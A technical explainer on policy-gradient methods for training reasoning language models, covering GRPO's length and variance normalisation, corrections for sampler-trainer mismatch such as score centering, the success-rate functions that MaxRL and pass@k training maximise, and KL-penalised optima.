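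In the original experiments, DeepSeek's researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 rollouts per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. The rewards came from a trained reward model, not a verifier. The researchers made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the new and old policies were the same when training computed the gradient. Every ratio was therefore 1 and clipping had no effect. The improvement came from comparing rollouts within each group.

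### Dividing by the length of the answer

The factor $1/T_i$ in GRPO's formula looks like bookkeeping, but it changes what the model learns. Suppose the correct rollout in the example has 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones have 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The last two columns give the weight on each token, in thousandths, under two ways of averaging:

| Rollout | Advantage | Divided by its own length | Divided by the group's average length |
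|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

Under the original formula, each token of the longest wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shortest one gets, so training favors longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, it favors shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets more reward. Some growth in the length of chains during training can therefore come from the formula rather than from any benefit of longer reasoning.

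Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Every token then receives the centred reward, 0.75 or −0.25. Han and Hu point out that this is the same as RLOO, apart from a constant factor. The method is therefore nearly the same as REINFORCE with a sensible baseline.

Many developers have changed only the averaging. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries, including TRL, verl and slime, now divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives the last column of the table. Tokens within a group then count equally, but a token in a group of long answers still counts for less than one in a group of short answers. "GRPO" on a model card may refer to any of these versions, so the name alone doesn't show how the model was penalised for long wrong answers.

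### Why the rollouts come from a different policy

PPO's ratio was meant for the small gap that opens when training reuses a batch. Large systems create wider gaps, for two separate reasons.

One problem is staleness, which occurs when the model has changed by the time a rollout reaches the learner. In a synchronous system, sampling and training take turns, and the chips wait for the slowest rollout. This wait is tolerable when rollouts are short, but Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others last hours or even days. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by sampling while the learner updates, but this makes rollouts stale, and different parts of a single rollout can come from different versions of the model. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, report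 running 2 and 8 versions behind on mathematics and 64 behind on tool use. Their asynchronous system completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous one.

The other reason is that the sampler and the trainer are different programs, one built to generate text quickly and the other to compute gradients. As Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, the sampler works through a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole batches, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Much of the difference comes from rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In one 4-bit number format, as Marek and Ryabinin illustrate, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2. The gap widens if the sampler runs at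 lower precision to save time. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the two programs can even pick different sub-networks. Researchers call these differences the training-inference mismatch.

Even small discrepancies like these have caused reinforcement learning runs to collapse, though the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Marek and Ryabinin cite one group that found 8-bit sampling stable with only a simple per-token correction. They also cite Microsoft AI, whose runs diverged even though it sampled at 16-bit precision and tried to keep the mismatch small.

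### Sequence ratios and token ratios

Importance sampling would correct both gaps exactly by reweighting each rollout by the ratio for its whole response, but that ratio becomes unusable for long chains. Over 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.001 per token multiplies to about 22,000, and a ratio of 0.999 to about 0.00005. Random differences partly cancel, but noise of 5% per token still typically multiplies or divides the product by about 150. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) confirms in experiments that the full correction produces extreme gradients.

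Most methods therefore correct each token separately, as PPO does, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Han and Hu explain that token-level ratios lead to a policy better than the sampler's, provided the step is small. But if the sampler is a rounded or outdated copy, it may be worse than the current trainer, and a policy that improves on the sampler can still be worse than the trainer. Bai and colleagues add that the advantages are also specific to the sampler. A token's advantage depends on how the rest of the chain goes, and the updated model may continue the chain differently.

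Single tokens can also have large ratios. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives it 1%, the ratio is 10. Methods differ in how they handle such outliers. The ranges below come from Marek and Ryabinin's comparison, which mostly used the defaults from the original papers or from a common library.

| Method | Ratio | Allowed range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
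| PPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | Drops the token if the update would push it further out |
| Truncated importance sampling, CISPO | Each token | 0 to 2 | Keeps the token with a weight of 2 |
| IcePop | Each token | 0.5 to 5 | Drops the token |
| GSPO | Whole response, averaged | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Drops the response if the update would push it further out |

Truncation caps the ratio. CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) does this too, and unlike in PPO, a token whose ratio exceeds the limit still contributes to the update. This can matter for rare tokens, whose ratios change most easily.

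GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) returns to using one ratio for the whole response, but replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean, $(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T)^{1/T}$. In the example of 10,000 tokens at 1.001 each, GSPO computes 1.001 instead of 22,000. The allowed range is correspondingly tight, and 1.001 lies outside it, so a correct response that had drifted this far would contribute nothing to the update. The geometric mean is not the true importance ratio, so GSPO too accepts bias in exchange for stability.

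### Score centering

Capping the ratios can also make the baseline bias the gradient. The proof that a baseline adds no bias assumes that the samples come from the same policy whose gradient is being computed. When they come from a different policy and the capped ratios don't fully correct for the difference, the term the baseline adds no longer averages to zero.

Suppose the trainer gives two possible next tokens, A and B, a probability of 50% each, but a rounding error makes the sampler choose A 60% of the time. Suppose also that every rollout earns a reward of 1, so neither token is better. The gradient with respect to A's score in the network is +0.5 when the sampler picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. The average should be zero, but it is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so training makes A more likely. The system then copies the new weights to the sampler, which still picks A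 too often because of the same rounding error, and the next update makes A more likely again.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. They split the expected update at any prefix into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Here $q$ is the sampler, $s$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability, or score, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ over the sampler's choices. Only the covariance depends on which tokens went with which rewards. The drift term pulls the trainer towards the sampler in proportion to the average reward. Subtracting the group mean shrinks the drift term but doesn't remove it, because the rewards then average to zero over the prompt but not at each prefix. For example, the average is still positive at a prefix that usually leads to a correct answer.

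Score centering removes the drift by subtracting $\bar s$ from each token's score. In the two-token example, the gradient becomes +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. The correction needs the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Storing them would take about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin record only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. This performed as well as the full calculation and took about the same time as training without score centering.

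One of their experiments supports the idea that the moving sampler causes the instability. They trained a small model on number puzzles with rewards of 1 and 0. When the model imitated a fixed sampler, training was stable and converged. When the sampler was a slightly distorted copy of the model itself, refreshed after each step, the same rewards gave the least stable runs, and training didn't converge.

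They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics while making the sampler progressively cruder. With 8-bit sampling, plain policy gradient was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they stored part of the sampler's working memory in 4 bits, plain policy gradient collapsed within 200 steps, but score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. At the crudest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncation 12%, and every other method finished below 5%.

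The large lead appears only at a setting that developers would have no good reason to choose. Marek and Ryabinin report that they had trouble finding natural conditions severe enough to separate the best methods, and that they used severe mismatch on short responses, of at most 1,024 tokens, as a stand-in for long training under mild mismatch. That is plausible if drift accumulates as they describe, but they did not run the long training. Staleness gave different results from rounding. When the sampler got new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncation or masking, and PPO's clipping, which had failed under crude rounding, did not fail.

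Han and Hu show that score centering changes nothing if a method uses one ratio for the whole response and subtracts the group mean. If a method instead uses capped ratios for each token, subtracting the group mean alone generally leaves a bias, which score centering removes.

Score centering can't correct for a learner that has moved far from the sampler, because the advantages still describe how the sampler would have continued. Bai and colleagues found that plain score centering got worse on number puzzles and mathematics as they refreshed the sampler less often. They therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the learner near the sampler. Combined with truncation, this gave the best results on all six of their agent tasks. It improved on score centering by 14.3% on AppWorld, a tool-use benchmark. On BabyAI, a simple game, it scored 9.9 times as high as the best competing method, which suggests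 that the other methods had barely learned the game.

### Removing the mismatch instead

Marek and Ryabinin assume that eliminating the mismatch is impractical because it would slow sampling too much. Shen and colleagues' result challenges that assumption. They made the two engines produce bitwise identical probabilities for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and sampling throughput fell by 8.7%. The remaining gap was staleness, and training ran stably for 20,000 updates using plain token-level importance sampling, with no caps or dropped samples. They argue that staleness changes the ratios smoothly, which importance sampling can handle, and that the erratic changes come from the software.

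If an overhead of under 10% holds for other models, matching the engines looks like the better option for anyone who can do the engineering, because it removes the error instead of estimating it. Zhang and colleagues have achieved the same exact agreement on Google's TPU chips. Score centering remains attractive for developers who deliberately use a low-precision sampler. Bai and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that unclipped ratios will be enough on every agent task with very stale rollouts. Nobody has yet compared the approaches on equal terms.

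### What open models use

The success of DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO the common starting point. Several of the corrections first appeared with open models in 2025. MiniMax published CISPO with MiniMax-M1, and the Ling Team published IcePop with a trillion-parameter reasoning model. The Qwen team developed GSPO. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for its commercial training service Tinker, lists importance sampling, PPO and CISPO among the built-in options. Tinker's customers can therefore switch between them with few other changes.

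Score centering spread quickly after the paper appeared in September 2026, and by December Lambert could name Tinker's StableReinforce and the model Ripple-65B as adopters. The software for matching engines now also covers DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1, which means others can train those models that way, but doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning at the frontier is mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, and that improvements in the learning signal come mainly from better data. The history of these methods fits that view fairly well. Since GRPO, most changes have aimed to keep the estimate stable, and the number on each token is still usually the final reward minus an average.

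## Which function of the success rate each method maximises

GRPO rescales rewards by dividing by their standard deviation, which is one of several ways to rescale them. Davis and Recht showed in October 2025 that the rescaling determines which function of the success rate training maximises, though designers usually present it as a way to reduce noise.

Their result covers rewards of 1 and 0. If $p(x)$ is the success rate on problem $x$, then REINFORCE, GRPO and several related methods each maximise an average over problems,

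$$J_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p(x))\big],$$

where $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the method. For REINFORCE, $h$ is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling, which averages the gradient over only the correct rollouts on each problem, it is approximately $\log p$. For GRPO it is approximately the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$.

With a single problem, the choice of $h$ hardly matters, since raising $h(p)$ always means raising $p$. When one model is trained on many problems, $h$ determines how much a gain on one problem counts relative to a gain on another. Suppose one update would raise the success rate on a hard problem from 0.10 to 0.15, and another would raise it on an easy problem from 0.90 to 0.95. REINFORCE weights the two gains equally. The logarithm increases by 0.41 for the first and 0.05 for the second. GRPO's function, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, increases by 0.15 and 0.19, so the gain on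 the easy problem counts slightly more.

By the chain rule, $\nabla h(p) = h'(p)\,\nabla p$. Each method therefore multiplies the gradient of each problem's success rate by a weight, $w(p) = h'(p)$.

### Deriving GRPO's function

A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a very large group, GRPO's advantage is therefore $(R-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update is

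$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi] - p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The last step holds because the first expectation in the numerator is $\nabla p$ and the second is zero, as shown in the derivation of REINFORCE. The weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

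The match is only approximate because real groups are small. Software also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves the maximised function closer to $p$.

Davis and Recht also give a recipe for maximising almost any smooth function $h$ of the success rate. Each rollout gets one number if it is correct and another if it is wrong, and the two differ by $h'(s/(M-1))$, where $s$ is how many of the other $M-1$ rollouts in its group succeeded. The function this actually maximises approaches $h$ as the group grows. Even a small change to GRPO can change the function it maximises to, for example, approximately the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, if it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

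### The reasoning chain as a hidden variable

The logarithm has a special place in statistics. Pre-training maximises the log-probability of the next token, and the natural counterpart for a reasoning model is the log-probability of the correct answer. But a reasoning model writes a chain $z$ first, and many different chains lead to the same answer. The probability of a correct answer is a sum over all of them:

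$$p(x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\; \mathbf{1}[z \text{ ends in a correct answer}].$$

The variable $z$ is called latent, or hidden, because the training data include the answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that maximise the average of $\log p(x)$. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out that the sum over possible chains can't be computed directly because their number is practically unlimited.

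Its gradient is easier to handle:

$$\nabla\log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi]}{\Pr(R=1)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(z \mid x)\ \big|\ R=1\big].$$

This is the average of the direction that makes each chain more likely, taken over successful chains only. Sampling until a fixed number of rollouts have succeeded gives an unbiased estimate. That takes about 100 rollouts per success when $p = 0.01$, and never ends when $p = 0$.

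Variational methods use a second model to find good chains more cheaply. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train a model $q$ that sees a correct answer $y'$ as a hint and writes a chain leading to it. They then use the bound

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y')\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big).$$

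The first term is high when $q$'s chains lead the reasoning model to the right answer. The second penalises chains that the reasoning model would be unlikely to write without the hint. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems and 48.2% for the method without the hint. The hint clearly helps, but GRPO was not run on the same data, so the result is little evidence on whether $\log p$ is a better target than GRPO's function.

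### Maximum likelihood with a fixed number of rollouts

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called MaxRL that works with a fixed number of rollouts and no second model. They start from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is 1 − pass@k, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is a weighted sum of pass@k gradients:

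$$\nabla\log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac12\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac13\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. MaxRL of order $T$ keeps the first $T$ terms, which gives the weight

$$w_T(p) = 1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

MaxRL samples $N$ rollouts, adds up the gradients of the successful ones, and divides by the number of successes $K$ instead of by $N$. If none succeed, it skips the problem. Otherwise, the successes have a total weight of 1, however rare they are. With one success in four rollouts, MaxRL gives the correct rollout a weight of 1, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline gives it 1/4. If all four succeed, both methods give each rollout 1/4.

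The proof that this estimator has the right average is short. When at least one rollout succeeds, its expected value is $\nabla\log p$, by the formula for the average over successful chains. At least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and otherwise the estimate is zero. Multiplying the two gives

$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} = w_N(p)\,\nabla p,$$

which is exactly the gradient for MaxRL of order $N$. Adding rollouts to REINFORCE makes the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy. Adding rollouts to MaxRL also brings the objective closer to the log-likelihood.

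The version that Tajwar and colleagues use in practice subtracts the group mean to reduce noise, so the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}.$$

In code, the only change from GRPO is to divide by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct rollout gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Because this version still skips groups with no successes, its order is $N-1$ instead of $N$.

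Without the baseline, MaxRL is the same as the rejection sampling rule that Davis and Recht analysed four months earlier. They also derived the exact function it maximises for a finite group, which is $\log p$ plus a constant and a correction that shrinks as the group grows. Tajwar and colleagues added the pass@k interpretation, the baseline, and a large set of experiments.

### How much weight each problem gets

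The table compares the weights for a hard, a middling and an easy problem.

| Method | Function maximised | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | roughly the same | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| MaxRL, order 16 | pass@1 + … + pass@16 / 16 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |
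| Direct pass@16 training | pass@16 | 14 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |

The row for GRPO with groups of 16 comes from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups. The weight at $p = 0.01$ falls from 10 to 3.7 mainly because 85% of such groups contain no correct rollout and so contribute nothing. MaxRL falls short of the full likelihood weight of 100 for the same reason, and would need about 230 rollouts on the problem to reach 90% of it. *SERA* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed budget of rollouts unequally among problems to bring their relative weights closer to those of the likelihood.

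GRPO's weights are symmetric, so a problem the model almost always solves gets as much weight as one it almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this extra weight on easy problems contributes to the loss of variety that researchers often see after GRPO training.

Equal weights don't mean equal influence, because $\nabla p$ is itself small when nearly all rollouts have the same result. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, make this explicit by writing

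$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_S - g_F),$$

where $g_S$ and $g_F$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over successful and failed rollouts. Multiplying the weight by $p(1-p)$ gives the strength of the whole update. It is $p(1-p)$ for REINFORCE, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for maximum likelihood. At $p = 0.01$ these come to about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.99. Only under maximum likelihood do the hardest problems get the strongest updates.

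Tajwar and colleagues describe GRPO as giving extra weight to hard problems compared with REINFORCE, while Zhou and colleagues find that it is biased towards easy ones compared with maximum likelihood. These findings are consistent because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, so a weight of 10 on $\nabla p$ at $p = 0.01$ is the same as a weight of 0.1 on $\nabla\log p$.

### MaxRL's experiments

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, sampling class labels and giving a reward of 1 for the right one. The untrained network guessed right about 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL improved as the number of samples grew, and with 1,024 or more it performed about as well as ordinary supervised training. This matches the theory,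 but the test is an extreme case for REINFORCE, because language models start reinforcement learning with much higher success rates on many of their problems.

The second test used mazes on a 17 × 17 grid. A transformer with 3 million parameters learned the output format from example solutions, then trained by reinforcement learning on a set of 1 million mazes. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

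The third test trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a language model with 360 million parameters, on the small GSM8K training set for up to 50 epochs, with 128 rollouts per problem. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly and overtook them after about 30, so a shorter run would have favoured GRPO.

The table shows results in per cent. The maze figures come from a separate comparison that used less compute, with smaller batches and 20,000 steps. PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis, trains directly on pass@k, with $k = 16$ here.

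| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, the methods are within four points of each other at pass@1, but MaxRL leads GRPO by almost 35 points at pass@1024. The choice of function mostly affected how many problems the model could solve given many attempts.

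The largest test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, both trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per response. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. MaxRL improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out any correct answer, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL for the same result. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23.

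The saving in samples overstates the practical benefit. MaxRL's chains were generally longer during training, so the saving in tokens is probably smaller. Many tasks also lack a perfect verifier to identify correct samples. When each model's most frequent answer was used as its final answer, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model scored 26.7% on AIME 2025 and the GRPO model scored 23.3%, a difference of one problem. The gap was larger on BeyondAIME, a harder set, where MaxRL scored 14% and GRPO 7%.

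### Training on pass@k directly

If users will sample $k$ answers and keep any that passes a check, training on pass@k itself seems natural. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first doing this with reinforcement learning, and Walder and Karkhanis with extending it to rewards other than 1 and 0.

Differentiating $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a weight of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. An extra success on a problem matters for pass@8 only if the other seven attempts fail. Decugis and colleagues describe a version of Tang's method that reinforces a correct rollout only if the other seven in its group fail. At a success rate of 0.5, only 3% of groups have exactly one success, so the model learns almost nothing more from a problem it solves half the time.

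Several researchers found that pass@k training can lower pass@1, even though the gradients of the two objectives point the same way on any single problem. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the parameters that all problems share. An update that helps with one problem can hurt another, and pass@k training puts most of its weight on the hard problems.

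Suppose a model solves an easy problem with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.05. The pass@8 weights are about 0.0001 for the easy problem and 5.6 for the hard one. An update that raises the hard problem's success rate by 0.01 and lowers the easy one's by 0.02 reduces the average pass@1 by 0.005 but raises the average pass@8 by about 0.028, so training on pass@8 favours it.

Barakat and colleagues give an exact condition for when pass@k and pass@1 conflict. For each problem, they measure whether an update that improves it also improves average pass@1. The objectives conflict when the average of this measure, weighted by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, is negative, where $p$ is the success rate on the problem. Training on harder problems does not always worsen performance on the rest, so whether the objectives conflict depends on the model and the data. The conflict matters most when users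 can make only one attempt, or when they have no reliable verifier to choose among several.

Training on pass@k isn't always the best way to raise pass@k, either. In Tajwar and colleagues' tests, PKPO trained for pass@16 but scored lower on it than MaxRL, with 76.7% against MaxRL's 92.2% on the mazes and 53.6% against 60.3% on GSM8K. They suspect that combining many values of $k$ makes better use of the data. PKPO's implementation may also be partly responsible, since *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* found that Walder and Karkhanis's estimators can overstate the advantages.

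### Does the choice of function matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of the success rate $p$ to $p$ itself. All increasing functions of $p$ have the same optimum, a model that answers every problem correctly with probability 1. Davis and Recht compare choosing a function to choosing between hinge loss and log loss in classification, two measures of error that produce comparable classifiers given enough data.

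Nobody disputes that the functions share an optimum when the model is flexible enough to solve every problem, but real training runs stop far short of it. Until then, the function determines which problems improve first, and the model stops getting correct rollouts to learn from on any problem where its success rate falls close to zero. Davis and Recht accept that the function may affect the course of training and that the best choice will depend on the context. Their disagreement with Tajwar and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether the logarithm deserves special status.

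Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective, by analogy with supervised learning. Davis and Recht had already objected that $\log p$ cannot naturally be read as maximum likelihood unless a problem has only one correct answer. A problem with several correct answers resembles a classification task in which several labels count as right. *CurveRL* (2026) likewise describes the use of the likelihood as heuristic, and instead sets each problem's weight from the distribution of success rates across the training set. The analogy is a reason to try $\log p$, but whether it works better is an empirical question.

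*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to doubt that the logarithm is always best. It uses weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives REINFORCE, $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood, and larger values put even more weight on hard problems. (*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) similarly uses a temperature to move the weights from REINFORCE's to MaxRL's.) Raising $\gamma$ amplifies groups with very few successes, which give the noisiest estimates. It also makes the updates larger, so in a comparison at a fixed learning rate, an objective can appear better because of its bigger steps. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on the metric, the noise and how easily each problem's success rate changes.

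Larger steps could also explain part of MaxRL's lead in its own experiments. Tajwar and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in each language-model comparison, and MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO. However, this is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap at pass@1024. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on questions that the model generates itself, found no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but those early runs were not controlled, so they are weak evidence against MaxRL.

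The best independent evidence comes from Decugis and colleagues at Meta, who worked with larger models, of 7 to 35 billion parameters, on competitive programming, mathematics and software repair. They multiplied the Dr. GRPO advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, which makes the update strongest at a success rate of $1/(1+\alpha)$. Pass@100 was highest when that peak was between 0.25 and 0.4. This weighting maximises $(1-(1-p)^\alpha)/\alpha$, which is pass@k with $k = \alpha$, apart from a constant factor. The best training objective for pass@100 was therefore roughly pass@1.5 to pass@3.

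This supports Tajwar and colleagues' main point, since the function did change what the models learned. It also suggests that the best emphasis on hard problems is milder than the logarithm's, which makes updates strongest as $p$ approaches zero. MaxRL's emphasis is also milder when it uses few rollouts. By the same measure, its updates peak at a success rate of about 0.26 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.17 with 16. Some of MaxRL's success may therefore depend on approximating the likelihood only loosely, although its results on GSM8K kept improving as the number of rollouts rose to 128.

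## Limits on drift, randomness and length

A success rate doesn't measure how a model reaches its answers. Two policies that are right 80% of the time score the same, even if one always writes nearly the same 500 tokens and the other uses many different methods and 30,000 tokens per answer. Developers who care about the difference add terms to the reward or restrict the policy updates.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

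The oldest such term penalises drift away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It measures drift by the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the current policy writes. The objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

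To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$.

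With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct response gets the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong one gets 1. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $p$, the best policy's success rate $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of success rise from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, a success rate of 0.94. With the same $\beta$, a success rate of 0.0001 rises only to about 0.015. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the same $\beta$ therefore has different effects on different models. Reaching 90% success requires $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.45$ if it succeeds half the time.

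The penalty also distinguishes between policies that earn the same reward. On reward alone, a policy that always writes one memorised correct solution scores a perfect 1, and so does a policy that uses every correct solution in turn. With the penalty, the best policy keeps the relative probabilities that the reference policy gives to correct responses. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed.

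He argues that real training will often miss this target, because a network may be unable to represent the filtered model, while memorising one correct response is easy. At small $\beta$, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. In his example, sequences have three tokens from a vocabulary of three and are correct if the first and last tokens match. His policy chose each token based only on the previous one. It put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences at $\beta = 0.2$, and on just one at $\beta = 0.1$. A language model uses its whole prefix, so this restriction is unrealistic. However, he also found collapse at small $\beta$ when the policy could use both earlier tokens and so could have represented the filtered model.

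### The log-ratio as an advantage

The same optimum implies a score for every token. Let $Z(s)$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations from prefix $s$, and let $V^*(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $Z(s_{t+1})/Z(s_t)$, so

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

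This has the form of an advantage, with $V^*$ in place of the ordinary value. Rafailov and colleagues derived it for language models in 2024. The log-ratios along a rollout sum to $R - V^*(x)$, so we can split the final reward among the tokens by comparing two sets of token probabilities, without a critic.

In the example with two equally likely strategies, where A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%, the best policy at $\beta = 0.2$ chooses A about 80% of the time. The log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, is +0.09 for A and −0.18 for B, compared with ordinary advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. Both values are smaller in magnitude because the best policy can also improve the steps after the choice, which makes choosing B less of a disadvantage.

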